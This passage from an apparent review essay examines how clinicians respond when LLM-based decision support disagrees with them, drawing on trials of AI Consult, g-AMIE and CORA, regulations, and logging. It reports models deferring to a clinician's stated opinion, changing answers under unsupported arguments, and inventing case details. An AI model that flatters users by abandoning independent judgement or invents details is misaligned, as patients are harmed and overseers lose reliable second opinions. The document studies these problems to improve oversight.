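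A similar gap between simulated and arbitrated results probably does exist for language models. Counting the correct diagnoses a model adds to a clinician's list shows how much the clinician could gain, but the clinician may not accept those diagnoses. In the nephrology trial described earlier, more than half of the clinicians' wrong answers remained wrong after they saw a correct suggestion from GPT-5.

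However, the right rate of overruling will be very different. Only about one in 100 of the AI-only flags in the live screening studies led to a cancer diagnosis, so reviewers had good reason to dismiss most of them. GPT-5 was right in 77% of the nephrology cases, so a clinician who dismissed its suggestions as readily as the screening panels did would miss many correct diagnoses.

A language model can also give reasons for its answer, while the AI in the NHS arbitration study only drew boxes. Reasons could help a clinician see why the model disagrees and check the findings it relies on. But they could also make a wrong answer more convincing, and we cannot tell from the screening results whether the correct opinions saved by explanations would outnumber the errors they caused.

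Hospitals will find it harder than screening programmes to learn which disagreements with a model were mistakes. Screening programmes invite women back and can link their mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. But a hospital patient whose clinician rejects a model's suggestion may recover without a confirmed diagnosis or go to another hospital. Unless someone follows up these patients, the hospital cannot count the correct suggestions its clinicians rejected.

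## What happens after the AI disagrees

Breast screening programmes have a panel to settle disagreements. When an AI disagrees with a clinician's plan in general practice or on a hospital ward, that clinician usually decides alone whether to change it. Three kinds of procedure are meant to make that decision safer.

| Procedure | What the AI sees | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| The AI checks the clinician's plan | The clinician's notes, diagnosis and prescriptions | The clinician |
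| The AI works up the case and a physician approves it | The patient's own answers | The approving physician |
| The clinician must respond to dissent | Depends on the tool | The clinician, or a colleague after escalation |

An AI that reads the clinician's plan before commenting on it can catch a dangerous dose or a missing test. But its opinion isn't independent, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

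### An AI that checks the plan

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a critic that Penda Health built for its clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients there. Each time they finish a field such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends what they have written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

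Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main seven-week period, they found diagnostic errors 16% less often and treatment errors 13% less often in the group with the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group's patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

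The physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the final signal for the diagnosis was green, compared with 35% where it was yellow and 46% where it was red. For the choice of tests, error rates were similar for all three colours, at 31% for green, 33% for yellow and 29% for red. These rates are rough because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Still, a clinician who treats a green tick as a second opinion in favour of the diagnosis will be too confident.

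Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of an almost identical version with 103 clinical officers, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The paper appeared in June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

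Expert reviewers in that trial preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but better notes may not mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers drafted a plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading an LLM's feedback. A physician examined the same patient separately and later compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The feedback led health workers to change prescriptions for 54% of patients. Yet the physicians found missing diagnoses just as often in the revised plans, and the share of plans with a missing medication fell only from 38.3% to 35.8%.

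Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to review the records of 59 of these patients. The academics clearly preferred the revised plans, while the physicians who had examined the patients saw no significant improvement. The academics may have been right, since they seem to have given more weight to untreated high blood pressure. But this disagreement is a reason for caution about studies that judge care from records alone, such as the one by Korom and colleagues.

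The critic's feedback also depended on what the health worker had written. In a further test, the researchers replaced the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, kept the health worker's plan, and generated the feedback again. Suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. The health worker's plan may have influenced the model, although gaps in the physician's notes could also explain this.

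### Why clinicians leave alerts unanswered

The first version of AI Consult waited for the clinician to click a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. A tool that runs automatically covers every visit but can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians start dismissing alerts because too many are unhelpful. In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda had to relax the threshold. Closing one alert could also trigger another about an unfinished section. When Penda tried running the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract.

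Penda measures the response to alerts with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal in any category is still red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", calculating the alerts without displaying them. The rate was initially 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Despite the lower average, the rate rose again towards the end among the clinicians who left the most alerts in red.

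The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of its red alerts, and the experts rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions (72%) unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came after the clinician had followed the advice at least in part. Partly corrected plans therefore seem to be a bigger problem than ignored alerts. But the experts had to read each alert to rate it, so they may have anchored on its advice.

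Following more of the advice only helps if the advice is good. In Nigeria, the model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Abaluck and colleagues had trained the health workers to treat the feedback as fallible and adopt only what they agreed with. Judging by their figures, the health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away, so they barely distinguished between the two. In one case, the model advised starting treatment only if a malaria test was positive, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

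### An AI that hands over a finished case

In the second procedure, the AI interviews the patient first. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text chat. A separate component checks each message and tries to remove any diagnosis or advice specific to that patient. After the interview, the system writes a note with a differential diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising physician can edit both, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

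Only the AI's opinion is independent here, because the system receives input only from the patient, while the physician reads the AI's conclusions before reaching any of their own.

The researchers used 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews and wrote the same documents. The supervisors did not know who had written each document.

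| Who interviewed the patient | Leading diagnosis correct | Message approved, with or without edits |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 82% | 93% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63% | 93% |
| Early-career physicians | 53% | 80% |

The supervisors approved the first two groups' messages equally often, although the AI's leading diagnosis was right much more often. Approval is therefore a poor measure of whether a physician has caught the errors in a case.

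Editing did not help much either. Independent evaluators thought the supervisors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about 7% of cases and worsened them in 22%. An accurate draft leaves little to improve, and the supervisors could not question the patient while reviewing it. They consistently corrected details the AI had invented, but when they shortened its long notes, they sometimes deleted the reasons for the differential, which a later clinician would need in order to check it. Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study.

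Researchers have since tested a related version of AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care visit. A physician watched each chat live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became distressed or asked to end it. No chat had to be stopped. The researchers sent the transcript and the AI's list of possible diagnoses to a different clinician, who then saw the patient.

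Clinicians returned 60 surveys about these visits, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to read the material. In 75% of the other 44, they found it helpful, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study did not establish whether those changes were improvements.

The AI's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but that figure may be too high. In 52 of the 98 cases analysed, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was based on the judgement of a clinician who may have already read the AI's list. Brodeur and colleagues had reviewers establish the final diagnosis from the patient's chart without seeing the AI's output, but this could not remove any influence the AI had on what the clinician wrote in the chart. Neither AMIE study recorded the physician's own diagnosis before showing them the AI's, so neither can show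 how often the AI changed a physician's mind for better or worse.

### When the evidence looks convincing

Giving clinicians the AI's evidence should help them decide whether to accept its dissent. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

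Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA was initially right, but not both.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

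Evidence that seemed supportive led physicians to correct more of their errors but also to abandon more of their correct answers. Relying on it still helped overall, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the first column. At these rates, the apparent evidence would help physicians overall as long as the AI was right in more than about 46% of such cases. With a less accurate system, or on a ward's most difficult patients, relying on such evidence could do more harm than good.

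The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the quality of the passages, so cause and effect could be reversed. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its passages more generously. The researchers suggest that software should show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic.

Every physician in this study had to think about the question before seeing any advice, yet they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when the evidence for a wrong one looked good. In the earlier experiments with kidney specialists and veterinary radiologists, clinicians who answered first were often slow to accept correct advice. Answering first records the clinician's own view, but the clinician still needs a way to test the AI's argument.

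### Requiring a response to dissent

A hospital could require clinicians to give a reason when they reject the AI's advice, or to ask a colleague to review the case. The AI Consult studies did not test such a rule, since clinicians only had to acknowledge a red alert.

In the Nigerian study, health workers reported an error by the AI in only 0.5% of encounters, but 10 of 18 said afterwards that its feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that workers reported so few errors because each report required a written explanation. If clinicians can accept advice with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, requiring a reason will encourage automation bias. Accepting and rejecting should therefore take the same effort. For example, clinicians could choose a reason from a short list.

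A colleague's review is harder to arrange. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so if 20% of visits were left in red, colleagues would have to review about 200 cases daily. Many clinicians also work alone. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice, nine of whom used AI to check a view they had already formed. One, who had no senior physician at hand, said "I … really just want it confirmed". A doctor who includes that view in the question is likely to have it confirmed, even if it is wrong.

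A workable rule might have four steps:

1. The software states its objection, the finding behind it and how serious the possible harm is.
2. The clinician changes the plan, orders a test that could settle the question, or keeps the plan, and selects a reason in each case.
3. If the clinician keeps the plan despite a risk of serious harm, a colleague assesses the patient's data before seeing either opinion, then compares both. In an emergency, treatment goes ahead and the review follows.
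4. Colleagues later review a random sample of the other disagreements.

The colleague could overrule the AI's objection, but the hospital would need to decide in advance whether they could also overrule the treating clinician. The studies above tested only parts of this procedure. A further human review can also remove good advice, as happened when the breast-screening arbitrators dismissed correct AI recalls, so the hospital would need to check the colleagues' decisions too.

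### What regulators require

One of the FDA's conditions for decision support not to count as a medical device is that clinicians can "independently" review the basis for a recommendation. "Independently" applies to the clinician's review, not to how the software reaches its opinion. The CORA results suggest that this condition offers limited protection, because physicians who had reviewed the basis for a wrong answer often accepted it.

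The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

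The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals should check which date is in force.

Article 14 addresses people relying too much on AI, but not AI deferring to people. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage. So neither the US conditions nor the EU's oversight rules require an AI opinion that is independent of the clinician's. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit. A hospital that wants an independent opinion will have to specify it when buying or configuring the software.

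### What a hospital can log

The left-in-red rate measures how often alerts persist, but not why the others clear. AI Consult checks the record again after the clinician edits it, so an alert may clear because the clinician fixed the problem or because they added a sentence that changed the model's output. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-4o changed its answers in response to unsupported arguments in several of the experiments described earlier, but neither Kenyan study examined it. A hospital that rewards clinicians for clearing alerts may encourage both kinds of edit.

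To tell these explanations apart, the log needs the answers and the exact text behind them at each stage.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer from the findings alone | How often it disagrees independently |
| The AI's answer after it reads the clinician's opinion | Deference to the clinician |
| The clinician's answer before and after seeing the AI's | Automation bias, or neglect of good advice |
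| The response to each alert, the reason and the time taken | Alert fatigue |
| Later test results and diagnoses | Who was right |

Shadow mode is a convenient way to collect the first item. A critic such as AI Consult could run a second, hidden check using only the symptoms, examination and test results. If a tool already gives an independent answer, the hidden run could add the clinician's opinion.

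Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 cases this way. Given only the findings, the AI disagrees with the clinician in 300 of them. After seeing the clinician's diagnosis, it switches to that diagnosis in 180 of those 300. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the hospital also reruns the 300 cases without the diagnosis, and the AI matches the clinician in 30. Deference therefore accounts for about 150 of the switches, or half of the original disagreements.

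Next, the hospital follows up the 180 cases. The people who judge the outcomes should not know which answer came from the AI. If the clinician was right in 110 cases, the AI's original answer was right in 50, and neither was right in 20, then a tool that showed only the AI's second answer would have withheld 50 correct warnings. It would also have spared clinicians 130 objections that proposed a wrong diagnosis, though in 20 of those cases the clinician was wrong too, and an objection might have prompted another look. Reporting only the deference rate would hide this trade-off.

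The log should also record which model produced each answer. Brodeur and colleagues switched models halfway through their study because the first had become too slow. If a hospital's disagreement rate changes after a switch like this, the new model may be the reason, rather than the clinicians.

Even a complete log of disagreements omits the errors that the clinician and the AI both make. Abaluck and colleagues could count some of these errors because they offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered one. About 11% of adults in the anaemia analysis had an abnormal result. The health workers' original plans, their AI-assisted plans and the physicians' plans each omitted the test for about nine in ten of those patients. A hospital could look for shared errors on a small scale by testing or reviewing a random sample of cases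 in which the clinician and the AI agree.
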